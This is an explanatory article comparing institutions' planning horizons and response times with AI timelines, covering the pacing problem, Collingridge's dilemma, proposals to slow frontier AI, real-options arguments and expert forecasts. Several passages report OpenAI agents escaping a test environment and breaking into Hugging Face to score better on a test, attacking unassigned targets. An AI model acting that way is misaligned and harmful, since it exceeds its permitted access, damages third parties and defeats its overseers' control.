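# Institutional planning horizons and the pace of AI development

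## What a planning horizon is and how it can fail to fit

A planning horizon is how far ahead an institution looks when it makes a plan. Companies commonly plan a quarter, a year or five years ahead. Elected governments tend to plan for a term of four or five years, mortgage lenders for thirty years, and Britain's Forestry Commission for more than a century. These horizons differ mostly for good reasons. Oaks grow slowly, for example, and shareholders want results every few months.

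Artificial intelligence follows none of these calendars. Several companies are trying to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which means AI that matches or beats skilled people at most cognitive work. A related term, *transformative AI*, means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters disagree widely about when either will come. Such a forecast is called an *AI timeline*, and ideally it gives a range of probabilities rather than a single year. Whether a parliament, a pension fund or a power company is ready depends on how the timeline compares with the institution's own timescales, and every institution has several.

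### Four measures

An institution's *look-ahead* is how far into the future it considers consequences when making a decision. A forestry service planting oaks has to consider the climate and the timber market a hundred years on, so its look-ahead is about a century.

A *review cycle* is the time between an institution's regular opportunities to change course. A town council typically has two, because it sets a budget every year and faces an election every four years.

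*Response time* runs from recognising a problem to having a working rule or programme in force. For example, teachers at a school might notice in October that phones are disrupting lessons. The head consults parents over the winter, the governors vote in spring, and a ban starts the next September. The response time is eleven months, even though the rule is simple.

*Commitment length* is how long a decision binds the institution and remains hard to reverse. A bank that lends at a fixed rate for thirty years is bound by that rate even after the manager who approved it has retired.

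The four can differ widely within one organisation. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, a paper on climate policy, gives the example of a hydropower dam, which may run for a century or more while its operators manage it under concessions lasting decades and budgets of a year or less. The people making daily decisions about a hundred-year commitment may therefore look only twelve months ahead.

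### Three ways to miss

People use "mismatch" to describe at least three different failures. Let T be the number of years until some milestone arrives.

With *short sight*, a consequence falls further in the future than the institution looks ahead. A council that looks four years ahead when deciding whether to train more clerks will give no weight to a consequence eight years away, even if the council is otherwise quick and competent.

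A *late response* happens when the milestone arrives within the institution's response time. Even if the institution foresaw the milestone and started work the same day, it has no rule in force when the milestone arrives.

*Lock-in* happens when the milestone arrives during a commitment that the institution cannot undo. It can happen to institutions that decide quickly, since a council can sign a twenty-year contract in an afternoon. The advice that institutions should move faster is therefore incomplete. Moving faster prevents late responses but not lock-in, and it may make lock-in worse if it means thinking less before signing.

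If an institution needs more time to respond than it looks ahead, it will be late for everything that requires special preparation, however far away the event is. Suppose a council looks five years ahead and needs seven years to act. A milestone twenty years away comes into view in year fifteen, so the council starts then and finishes in year twenty-two, two years late. If the milestone is only three years away, the council starts at once and finishes four years late.

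### The chance of being late

If a response takes R years and the milestone arrives after T years, the response is late when T < R. Nobody knows T, so the useful quantity is the probability of being late, P(T < R).

Here is an invented case. An agency needs six years to write a rule and bring it into force. A forecaster whom the agency trusts gives these chances that the milestone will have arrived:

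| Years from now | Chance that the milestone has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 60% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 20 | 80% |

The remaining 20% covers later dates and "never". With R at six years, the rule has a 50% chance of being late. A planner who looked only at the forecast's midpoint would miss that risk, because the milestone and the rule would both be six years away and the rule would seem to arrive just in time.

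The chance of being late depends on when the agency starts. If it had begun two years ago, only four years of work would remain and the chance would be 30%. If it waits two years before starting, the rule comes into force in year eight and the chance is 60%. Even if those two years pass quietly, the agency then faces a 56% chance of being late (50 of the remaining 90 percentage points), compared with the 50% it would have faced by starting straight away.

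Shortening R from six years to four also brings the chance down to 30%, so by this measure a two-year speed-up reduces the risk as much as a two-year head start. But starting early means drafting with less knowledge, while speeding up means more staff, fewer consultations or a simpler rule. The gain also depends on how the forecast spreads probability over the years. Going from six years to four removes 20 percentage points of risk, but going from ten to eight removes only 10.

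P(T < R) counts a one-month delay the same as a five-year delay, so the average length of the *governance gap*, the period in which a risk exists and no institution has a working means of managing it, is often more informative. If arrival is equally likely at any moment within each two-year band of the table, the six-year agency has a 10% chance of being about five years late, a 20% chance of being about three years late and a 20% chance of being about one year late. The average gap is 1.3 years, counting the cases with no gap as zero. For the four-year agency it is half a year. The speed-up from six years to four therefore cuts the chance of a gap by two fifths and the expected length of the gap by more than three fifths.

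R is also a guess. If the agency might need four years or eight, with equal odds, its chance of being late is the average of 30% and 60%, or 45%. That is slightly lower than with a flat six years, because this forecast gives less probability to each year after year six. A harder problem is that T and R may be related. A sudden run of AI advances could overwhelm an agency's few specialists and lengthen R, or it could frighten legislators into passing something within months, so a calculation that treats T and R as independent deserves some suspicion.

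An institution can't start responding until somebody has recognised the problem, and recognition takes time too. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, an article about AI in robots and other machines, Liu (2026) separates three delays: the time before effects become reliably visible, the time before institutions act on them, and the time before help reaches the workers or regions concerned. In Liu's example, mobile robots take over the carrying in a warehouse while people still pick and pack. Every job still exists, so employment statistics don't show the change. If the invented agency takes one year to notice, its six years become seven and its chance of being late rises to about 55%. An agency that waits for the milestone itself before starting is certain to be late, by the whole of R.

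Liu does not count public statements or preliminary consultations as a response, which is sensible when estimating R. But Liu does count the opening of a formal regulatory review, which seems generous because a review can run for years before any rule comes into force.

The same table can be used to estimate the risk of lock-in. Suppose a town signs a ten-year contract whose terms make sense only if the milestone is not reached in that time. The town has a 70% chance of regretting the contract. If it can leave at any time after year four, the chance of being stuck falls to 30%, and for at most four years, even though the town acts no faster and has no better foresight.

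### Why the definition moves the date

All of these calculations depend on which event T measures the time until. AGI is defined by what AI systems can do, and transformative AI by its effects on the economy and society, which can lag well behind capabilities. For robots, Liu lists capital spending, safety certification, fitting the machines to a site, maintenance and redesigning the work around them among the causes of delay.

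Suppose the table above is a forecast for AGI, and that economic upheaval follows four years later. An agency that takes six years to write a rule about unemployment will be late only if AGI arrives within two years, which has a 10% chance. An agency that takes as long to write a rule about misuse of the AGI systems themselves will be late if AGI arrives within six years, which has a 50% chance, so it has more reason to hurry.

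Definitions of AGI also vary. A forecaster who asks when AI will pass tests of most cognitive skills will name an earlier date than one who asks when AI could do whole jobs unaided, because a stricter condition can't be met before a looser one that it includes. AGI and transformative AI have no such fixed order. Narrower systems might together transform the economy without AGI, or AGI might exist for years in a few laboratories before much changed outside them. Comparing two forecasters' dates is therefore close to useless without also comparing their definitions.

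### The pacing problem

Most of the literature on late responses is in law, where writers use the term *pacing problem* for technology's tendency to change faster than the law that governs it. An essay in The Bridge (2018), reposted on a blog whose stated aim is to keep politicians' hands off the internet, offers three causes. Technologies such as chips, sensors and cloud storage get cheaper together, and inventors combine them. The public gets used to new products quickly and resists losing them. And American government has added new rules to old ones for so long that it adapts badly.

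The essay's main example is the US government's attempt in the late 1990s to break up Microsoft. In its account, the market changed while the case dragged on, and Firefox and Chrome became serious rivals to Microsoft's browser without any help from a court. The dates fit this account less well than the essay implies. Microsoft and the government settled in 2001, Firefox appeared in 2004 and Chrome in 2008, so these rivals cannot explain why the settlement was mild. The lawsuit may also have made Microsoft more careful while these rivals grew. If the essay's account is right, the delay did little harm, since competition did the regulator's job. The essay partly welcomes this, noting that many champions of innovation see the pacing problem as more of a "pacing benefit", but it grants that some technologies are dangerous enough to need oversight.

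The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses raises a more basic objection in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*. She observes that people who complain that law fails to "keep up" usually don't say what keeping up would mean, and that most new technology creates no need for law to catch up. Murder is illegal whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Where an existing rule already covers the harm and somebody can enforce it, as with fraud committed through an AI-written email, R is zero and there is no gap, however fast the technology moves. The calculation is worth doing only for harms that existing law misses, or that it covers on paper while nobody has the means to detect the offence.

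### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", because people don't yet know enough about a new technology's effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are plain, so much of the economy depends on the technology that control has become expensive and slow.

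Collingridge's dilemma is not quite the same as the pacing problem, though a 2018 post on the same blog, Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, treats it as in a sense a restatement. If a parliament could pass any law in a day, R would be close to zero and the pacing problem would disappear. The dilemma would remain, because the parliament still wouldn't know what to forbid in year one, and in year fifteen it would still face millions of users, investors and suppliers with something to lose. The constraint in the later period is commitment length, and the commitment belongs to society at large rather than to any one office.

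Collingridge's own remedies fit this reading. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Genus and Stirling say these remedies get much less attention than the dilemma, and complain that researchers often cite him but rarely engage with his work. He recommended keeping several technical options open so that nobody depends on one, and making technology less sensitive to error. By the same logic, a system of many small units leaves more room to change course than one with a few huge, specialised units. These measures make mistakes easier to undo, which helps even if prediction doesn't improve.

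Regulators have done better since 1980 than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates it as a tension between knowledge and control and looks for cases where regulators coped. Often the danger from a new technology was already familiar. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before making manufacturers clean them up, but they knew what exhaust fumes were. Tighter controls also helped cut estimated yearly deaths from coal-fired power in the United States from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to analyse in advance, and there it helped that a modest number of competent operators could build in many layers of backup.

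The article counts the cases where rules caught up as successes only if no sudden collapse or irreversible damage occurs while the rules lag behind. It also lists the kinds of risk that have gone worse: newly identified causes of harm, harms that depend on how people respond to an invention, and capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI fits all of these descriptions fairly well, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the precedent of the car.

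The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes a mismatch between AI systems, which improve significantly from month to month, and major legislation, which takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, so the technology can change while a policy is still being prepared. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" similar to Collingridge's, in which governments that act early risk adopting ineffective or even harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

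Collingridge assumed that the knowledge would eventually come, but with AI it may be out of date by the time it arrives. According to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned in 2026 that by the time authorities have enough data to understand a system, AI may already have moved on. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes even developers as deeply unsure of AI's future risks and uses. One participant laments that at least five years of discussion have produced no consensus on how to govern AI.

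## Four views of what to do about the mismatch

One remedy for late rules is to lengthen T, the time until the milestone, by slowing AI development. Another is to shorten R, the response time, by rebuilding institutions so that they look further ahead or act faster. Some people think T is already long enough, because an AI system changes little until people adopt it, and adoption takes decades. Others accept that T may be short but still advise legislators to wait, because nobody yet knows what a good rule would contain.

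Few people hold only one of these views. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued for three of them, at different times or on different subjects.

### Slow AI until institutions catch up

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that if the companies succeed, capabilities could improve faster than anyone can understand or control the resulting systems. They added that society may then need time to respond, but no company or country wants to be the only one to slow down, and nobody has built the means to slow everyone at once.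 They therefore asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" once AI does much of the research.

The letter's signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies want to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party checking that every rival has slowed too. The names on the letter are more impressive than the number of signers. By a count that Mowshowitz quotes, they made up about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined, though nearly 10% at Anthropic.

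A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score better on a cybersecurity test. The breach rattled OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, until then a leading advocate of speed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast that companies may have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

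Amodei made the fullest case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He likened American politics to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He argued that AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years it can take Congress to act.

Campaigners had called for a pause as early as 2023, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained in September why it made little sense then. A pause helps only if people use the time well, and the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anybody to much effect, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and Amodei thinks one or two extra years of studying them, before AI reaches critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk.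 He had changed his mind about speed because AI had been doing much more of the work of building its successors since about the summer, and because a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face breach attacked targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation, while still rejecting a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside their offices. Models could not pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding gains in safety. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

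The newest element is a "speed limit", under which a company that finishes a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the wait as 60 to 90 days. When each model helps build its successor, the wait delays every new model. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, during which it may still use the new model for safety work. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) links the shorter wait to pressure from investors and rivals. Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

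T. Häggström (2026), who wants AI development to stop altogether, supposes for the sake of argument in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. The table below adds up these waits over six generations, then makes every possible arrival date for the invented six-year agency later by the total.

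| Wait per generation | Total delay | Agency's chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% |
| 14 days | 84 days | 48% |
| 60 days | About 1 year | 40% |
| 90 days | About 1.5 years | 35% |

The longer waits come close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. All of these figures overstate the policy's effect, because older models and human researchers keep working during each wait. Fourteen days does almost nothing for an institution that works on a scale of years, though it might give a company's own safety team time to find a problem. Häggström compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

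The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has a much more ambitious plan for buying time. Its *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario of what the group calls Plan A, which it offers as a recommendation, not as its best guess about the future. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, and the world delays it until 2040. According to the group's announcement, superintelligence would have come in 2030 without that agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, gave the first principle as "buy time" in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published. AI research would continue, with progress every year, but at an ordinary pace.

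The central mechanism of Plan A is total research transparency. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, every frontier company must publish its algorithms and give access to its models, so countries don't have to take one another's word for how advanced their AI is. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", meant to keep progress reversible.

A ten-year delay would cut the hypothetical agency's chance of being late to zero. But the delay depends on an agreement between two rival powers. Governments tend to be slow to reach such agreements, and they would have to reach this one in time for the delay to help.

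David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, describes Amodei's proposals as "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that a big laboratory can spread the fixed cost of audits and evaluators over one family of models with enormous sales, while startups and the many businesses that run small custom models can't. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks adds that a regulator would leave models queuing for approval like drivers at an American licensing office, while China carried on without such rules.

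Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often with exemptions below some level of revenue or training cost. Kahn points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. If the exemptions last, most of the fixed-cost objection no longer applies, because a firm with a few custom models would be exempt. But they may not last, because computing gets cheaper, so a threshold set in computing power covers smaller companies each year unless somebody keeps raising it.

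Another worry remains even if the threshold is well drawn. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei answers that the limits should be law and should bind Anthropic too. Eleven weeks after the September essay, VandeHei and Allen could report no new laws, only a voluntary accord that the companies had signed at the White House. Meanwhile, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the companies themselves to work together, and said coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

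### Rebuild institutions to see further or act faster

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, also expect AI to advance very fast, but they put more weight on preparation than on delay. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) they argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about thirty-one hours. In that decade governments might have to deal with new weapons of mass destruction, would-be autocrats using AI, claims to resources in space, and digital minds that may deserve moral consideration.

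MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some of these problems can be left to future, smarter AI systems. Others will need solving before those systems are available, and some chances to act will pass early. For example, an agreement on who may claim resources in space is easier to reach while nobody knows which country will get there first.

MacAskill had earlier written *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021) with the philosopher Tyler John. The paper starts from the claim that future generations will vastly outnumber us and that their interests matter enormously. John and MacAskill argue that governments neglect future generations because officials know too little about the distant future, officials are as impatient as other people, and political institutions reward quick results. They propose government research bodies that study the long term, assessments of how a proposed law would affect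 posterity, citizens' assemblies on the future, and a legislative chamber to represent people not yet born.

A longer view would solve the problem for a council that looks five years ahead and needs seven years to act, because the council would see the milestone twenty years away in time to finish. The reforms do much less for an institution whose problem is a long response time, and posterity assessments could make it longer. Their nearest precedent is the environmental impact statement, which American agencies must write before major projects. The US Council on Environmental Quality found in 2020 that statements finished between 2010 and 2018 had taken four and a half years on average. Reforms also take time to adopt. A new chamber of parliament usually needs a constitutional amendment, and if that takes fifteen years, the chamber can't help with a milestone due in five.

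For this reason people who expect short timelines tend to be more interested in speed, and AI could help institutions move faster. In 2025 the British government announced that an AI tool had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, with nearly the same results as officials. It estimated that the tool could save 75,000 days of work a year. That spring the *Financial Times* reported that the United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to help write and amend its laws, and hoped to make lawmaking 70% faster.

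Suppose the hypothetical agency spends two of its six years reading evidence and drafting, and AI eliminates that time. Its chance of being late then falls to 30%, as it would with any cut from six years to four. That is a bigger gain than the 90-day wait gives, and it doesn't require the Chinese government's agreement. The remaining four years are taken up by bargaining, votes, court challenges and time for firms to comply, which software can't do much to shorten. A legislature could choose to shorten them, but people would then have less time to object.

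AI will also add to regulators' work. A drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American and European regulators, and Amodei expects AI to produce so many candidates that the regulators will be overwhelmed. He suggests that they decide now what evidence they would need before accepting, say, an AI prediction of toxicity in place of some animal tests, so that they could switch as soon as the method worked. Amodei therefore wants governments to slow AI while speeding up approval of the medicines it helps to discover. Settling the standard early is one of the better ideas under this heading, because it takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to a method that may fail.

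### Ordinary institutions have time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that much of the alarm confuses what AI can do with what it changes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world in familiar stages. Researchers improve the methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations rearrange their work around the products. The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners could buy electric motors decades before they got much out of them, because they first had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. The obstacles Liu lists for robots, such as safety certification and fitting machines to a site, are part of the same process.

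Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it should be. One of their examples is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospital use it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, which gives little early warning.

If effects spread at this pace, each sector's regulator can adapt its rules as they appear. Bennett Moses's observation that most new technology needs no new law supports this view. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over attempts to predict and block particular disasters. They oppose strict limits on who may have powerful models because such limits would concentrate power in a few companies, leaving fewer alternatives if one of them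 failed.

This view has trouble explaining harm that doesn't depend on adoption. Nobody had adopted the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and according to Nolan, one of the models involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Adoption also faces the fewest delays in AI research, because the people who use the system are the ones who built it. If AI speeds up AI development, capabilities could advance rapidly while hospitals and factories are still learning to use the technology.

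Narayanan and Kapoor's framework gives part of an answer. Mass unemployment, for instance, still requires thousands of employers to change how they work, however capable the models are. Defenders can also adopt AI, as attackers can. The breach gives their view some support, since Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, and told the police, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test. An ordinary company's security worked against attackers who were after test answers, but that is less reassuring if Amodei is right about what the next swarm could do.

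Evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had reached $65 billion by August 2026, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, partly because of demand for coding tools. Factory owners bought electric motors more slowly than that. But Kahn also writes that during three weeks of hiking, fishing and restaurants, AI did little more than summarise some web searches. AI may well be spreading quickly through software and slowly through most other areas of life, in which case the software industry's regulators have less time to act than other regulators.

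Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view has limits. In November 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo and two other members of the AI Futures Project. All five agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", roughly AI that can do whatever people can do, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They also thought governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself inside one company, and expected most existing benchmarks to saturate soon.

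That last point affects how much the events of 2026 count against them. High test scores are weak evidence against them because they predicted high test scores. Amodei's report that AI has sharply accelerated AI research since the summer is much stronger evidence, because it concerns the one way they accept that AI could stop being normal. His company has a great deal at stake in being believed, but the report also comes with a proposal that would slow the company down.

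### Wait before legislating

A *real option* is the right, without the obligation, to take some costly step later. Economists developed the idea to explain why a firm may sensibly put off building a factory that looks profitable today. Waiting has value if better information is coming and the investment can't be undone. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) is the standard treatment. A statute is similar to a factory because it is hard to pass and legislators seldom repeal one.

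In 2023 and 2024 Amodei reasoned along these lines. Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Amodei recalls a high risk that laws written in advance would impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that legislators could write better-aimed rules once the dangers were clearer.

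An example with invented numbers shows why this can be right even when a law looks worthwhile. A legislature can pass an AI law now or decide in the next period. The law would cost firms $40 billion, which they couldn't recover if it turned out to be unnecessary. There is a 50% chance that the danger is real. If it is, then without a law it does $10 billion of harm in the first period and $90 billion in the second. By the end of the first period, everybody will know whether the danger is real.

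| Choice | Loss if the danger is real | Loss if it isn't | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never legislate | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Legislate now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait, then legislate if needed | 50 | 0 | 25 |

Waiting is better than either legislating now or doing nothing. Compared with legislating now, it costs 10 more in half of the cases and saves 40 in the other half, for an average saving of 15. A simple comparison of costs and benefits would leave out waiting and favor legislating now, which costs 40, over doing nothing, which costs 50.

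In general, let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of the law, and h the harm done during the wait. Waiting is better when the expected saving from not passing a needless law, (1 − p) × C, is greater than the expected harm in the meantime, p × h. With these numbers, the advantage disappears once p reaches 80%, when waiting and legislating both cost 40.

The advantage of waiting also disappears when the early harm is large and irreversible. Suppose 60 of the 100 units of harm occur in the first period, perhaps because someone steals a model that can't be recovered. By the time the legislature knows the danger is real, passing the law would cause a loss of 40, equal to the harm it could still prevent. Waiting then leads to an average loss of 50, the same as never legislating, while passing the law at once leads to a loss of 40.

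A long response time has the same effect, but less visibly. Suppose that the whole harm of 100 would strike in year four and that clear evidence of it would appear in year two. If a law takes one year to pass and bring into force, the legislature can wait for the evidence, act in time, and lose only 20 on average. If a law takes three years, a legislature that waits for the evidence finishes in year five, too late for the evidence to be of any use, and loses 50 on average. If it started today, it would finish in year three and lose 40. Waiting would also be less useful if, as the UN panel fears, AI has moved on by the time authorities understand it, since evidence about last year's system may not help a legislature decide what to do about this year's.

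Supporters of waiting can answer that a legislature can prepare while it waits. If it spends 5 today on drafting a bill, hiring specialists and working out tests, and this cuts the response time from three years to one, its average loss is 25, against 40 for legislating today and 50 for waiting unprepared. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for something very similar, although most readers took it as a call to slow down. Legislating now can also do as well as waiting if the law can be repealed with little loss. In the first version of the example, where the evidence comes after one period, if repealing an unnecessary law recovered 30 of the 40 lost, the average loss from legislating now would be 25, the same as from waiting.

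Another weakness of the argument is that it leaves unclear which step is irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's early version, from 1974, used the example of developing wild land, where waiting meant leaving the land alone. Applied to AI, that reasoning would favour holding back the technology while people learn what it does. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a similar conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), where the best policy is to adopt a risky technology gradually as society learns about the risks. Anyone who uses real options to argue against legislation therefore has to show that laws are harder to undo than AI systems. This is somewhat plausible for American law, since the government has long been adding new rules to old ones. It is less plausible when the AI system is a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies, whereas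 Congress can still repeal a law.

The waiting period in Amodei's own option has now ended. The June 2026 essay declares that the risks are "clearly here" and calls for binding regulation, including government power to block dangerous models. It also describes the first official steps as at least a year out of step with the technology. Waiting produced the information, as the theory predicts, but the time Congress takes to respond began only once that information had arrived.

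### Where the views part

People who hold these views agree on more than their slogans suggest. Most would want outside evaluators to know what the leading companies are doing. Their disagreements stem from a few factual questions.

- **How soon will AI reach the milestones that matter?** If transformative AI is thirty years away, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ordinary institutions can cope, and there is time even for John and MacAskill's new chamber. If it's three years away, most institutional reform will miss it, and only a slowdown or rules already in preparation will help. The answer depends on whether T counts years to a capability or years to its effects.
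- **Do short terms of office cause the neglect?** John and MacAskill's reforms assume that institutions are a large part of the trouble. If voters and officials would neglect distant problems under any system, a chamber for future generations might neglect them too.
- **How fast can governments make rules and treaties?** Waiting makes sense only if the response is quicker than the warning is long. Plan A also needs speed, because two rival governments have to conclude its agreement before the race is over.
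- **Can institutions revise their long commitments?** Commitments that are cheap to change make early action safer, which weakens the case for waiting. They also make lock-in less of a worry. A pension promise or a power station may be much harder to revise than a regulation, and slowing AI down is the only one of the four approaches that would give those commitments more time to run out.
- **Which past designs transfer?** Amodei takes aviation regulators and bank supervisors as models, and Kahn takes restaurant inspection. A plane that fails its tests stays on the ground, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out during a test. Other designs, such as *triggers*, events agreed in advance that set off a prepared action, might give a legislature the benefit of waiting without the delay, if the event comes early enough and somebody notices it.

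## How soon might transformative AI arrive?

Published dates for the arrival of advanced AI range from 2027 to 2116. Forecasters poll experts, extrapolate a measurement, or infer what investors believe. Very few forecast transformative AI itself. Most forecast AGI, or an earlier point at which AI can take over the work of building AI.

### Polling experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly polls a fixed group of 339 AI experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also polls members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

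The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey that asked whether and when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

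Another question in the same survey comes closer to transformative AI. It used a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The industrial revolution presumably belongs somewhere between electricity and agriculture. The experts' chance of transformative AI by 2040 is therefore between 35%, the total for levels 9 and 10, and about 70%, the total for all three levels. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. Part of the difference is that the first estimate is an average and the second a median. The answers are also consistent if AI can transform the economy before any single system beats nearly every professional at nearly everything.

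In 2025 the institute described a slow, a moderate and a rapid course for AI up to 2030, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually say that each one fitted best. The average answer for the rapid course was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the report after critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who is sure that 23% of the panel will vote "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that progress will be rapid and everybody will vote "rapid", and who expects no such votes otherwise. For its 2026 question on AGI, the institute avoided this mistake by asking for a probability, but it is still the probability of a vote. Panelists who expect their colleagues to be slow to admit that AGI exists should give a later date than they would for AGI itself.

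Wording mattered even more in an older survey. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, polled 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another group's gave a 50% chance of the same for every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. The forecast for tasks also depended on how the question was asked. The 50% point was 17 years away when researchers had to name the year for it, and 34 years away when they had to give the chance by particular years.

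The 2047 date from the 2023 survey was 13 years earlier than the date from a similar survey in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. After three more years of progress, the 2023 figures are mainly useful for showing how quickly researchers' forecasts can change.

People with a keener interest in AI give earlier dates. In February 2026, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The Metaculus definition of AGI is too strict in that it includes handling objects with robots, and too loose in that it doesn't test long independent projects. Among 59 people attending a summit for AI safety leaders the same month, the median year for a 25% chance of AGI was 2030, and the median year for a 50% chance was 2033. AGI here meant AI able to take over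 more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs. This group probably leans toward early dates, because the organisers invited people who worry about AI risks, and people who expect AGI to be decades away are unlikely to make a career of AI safety.

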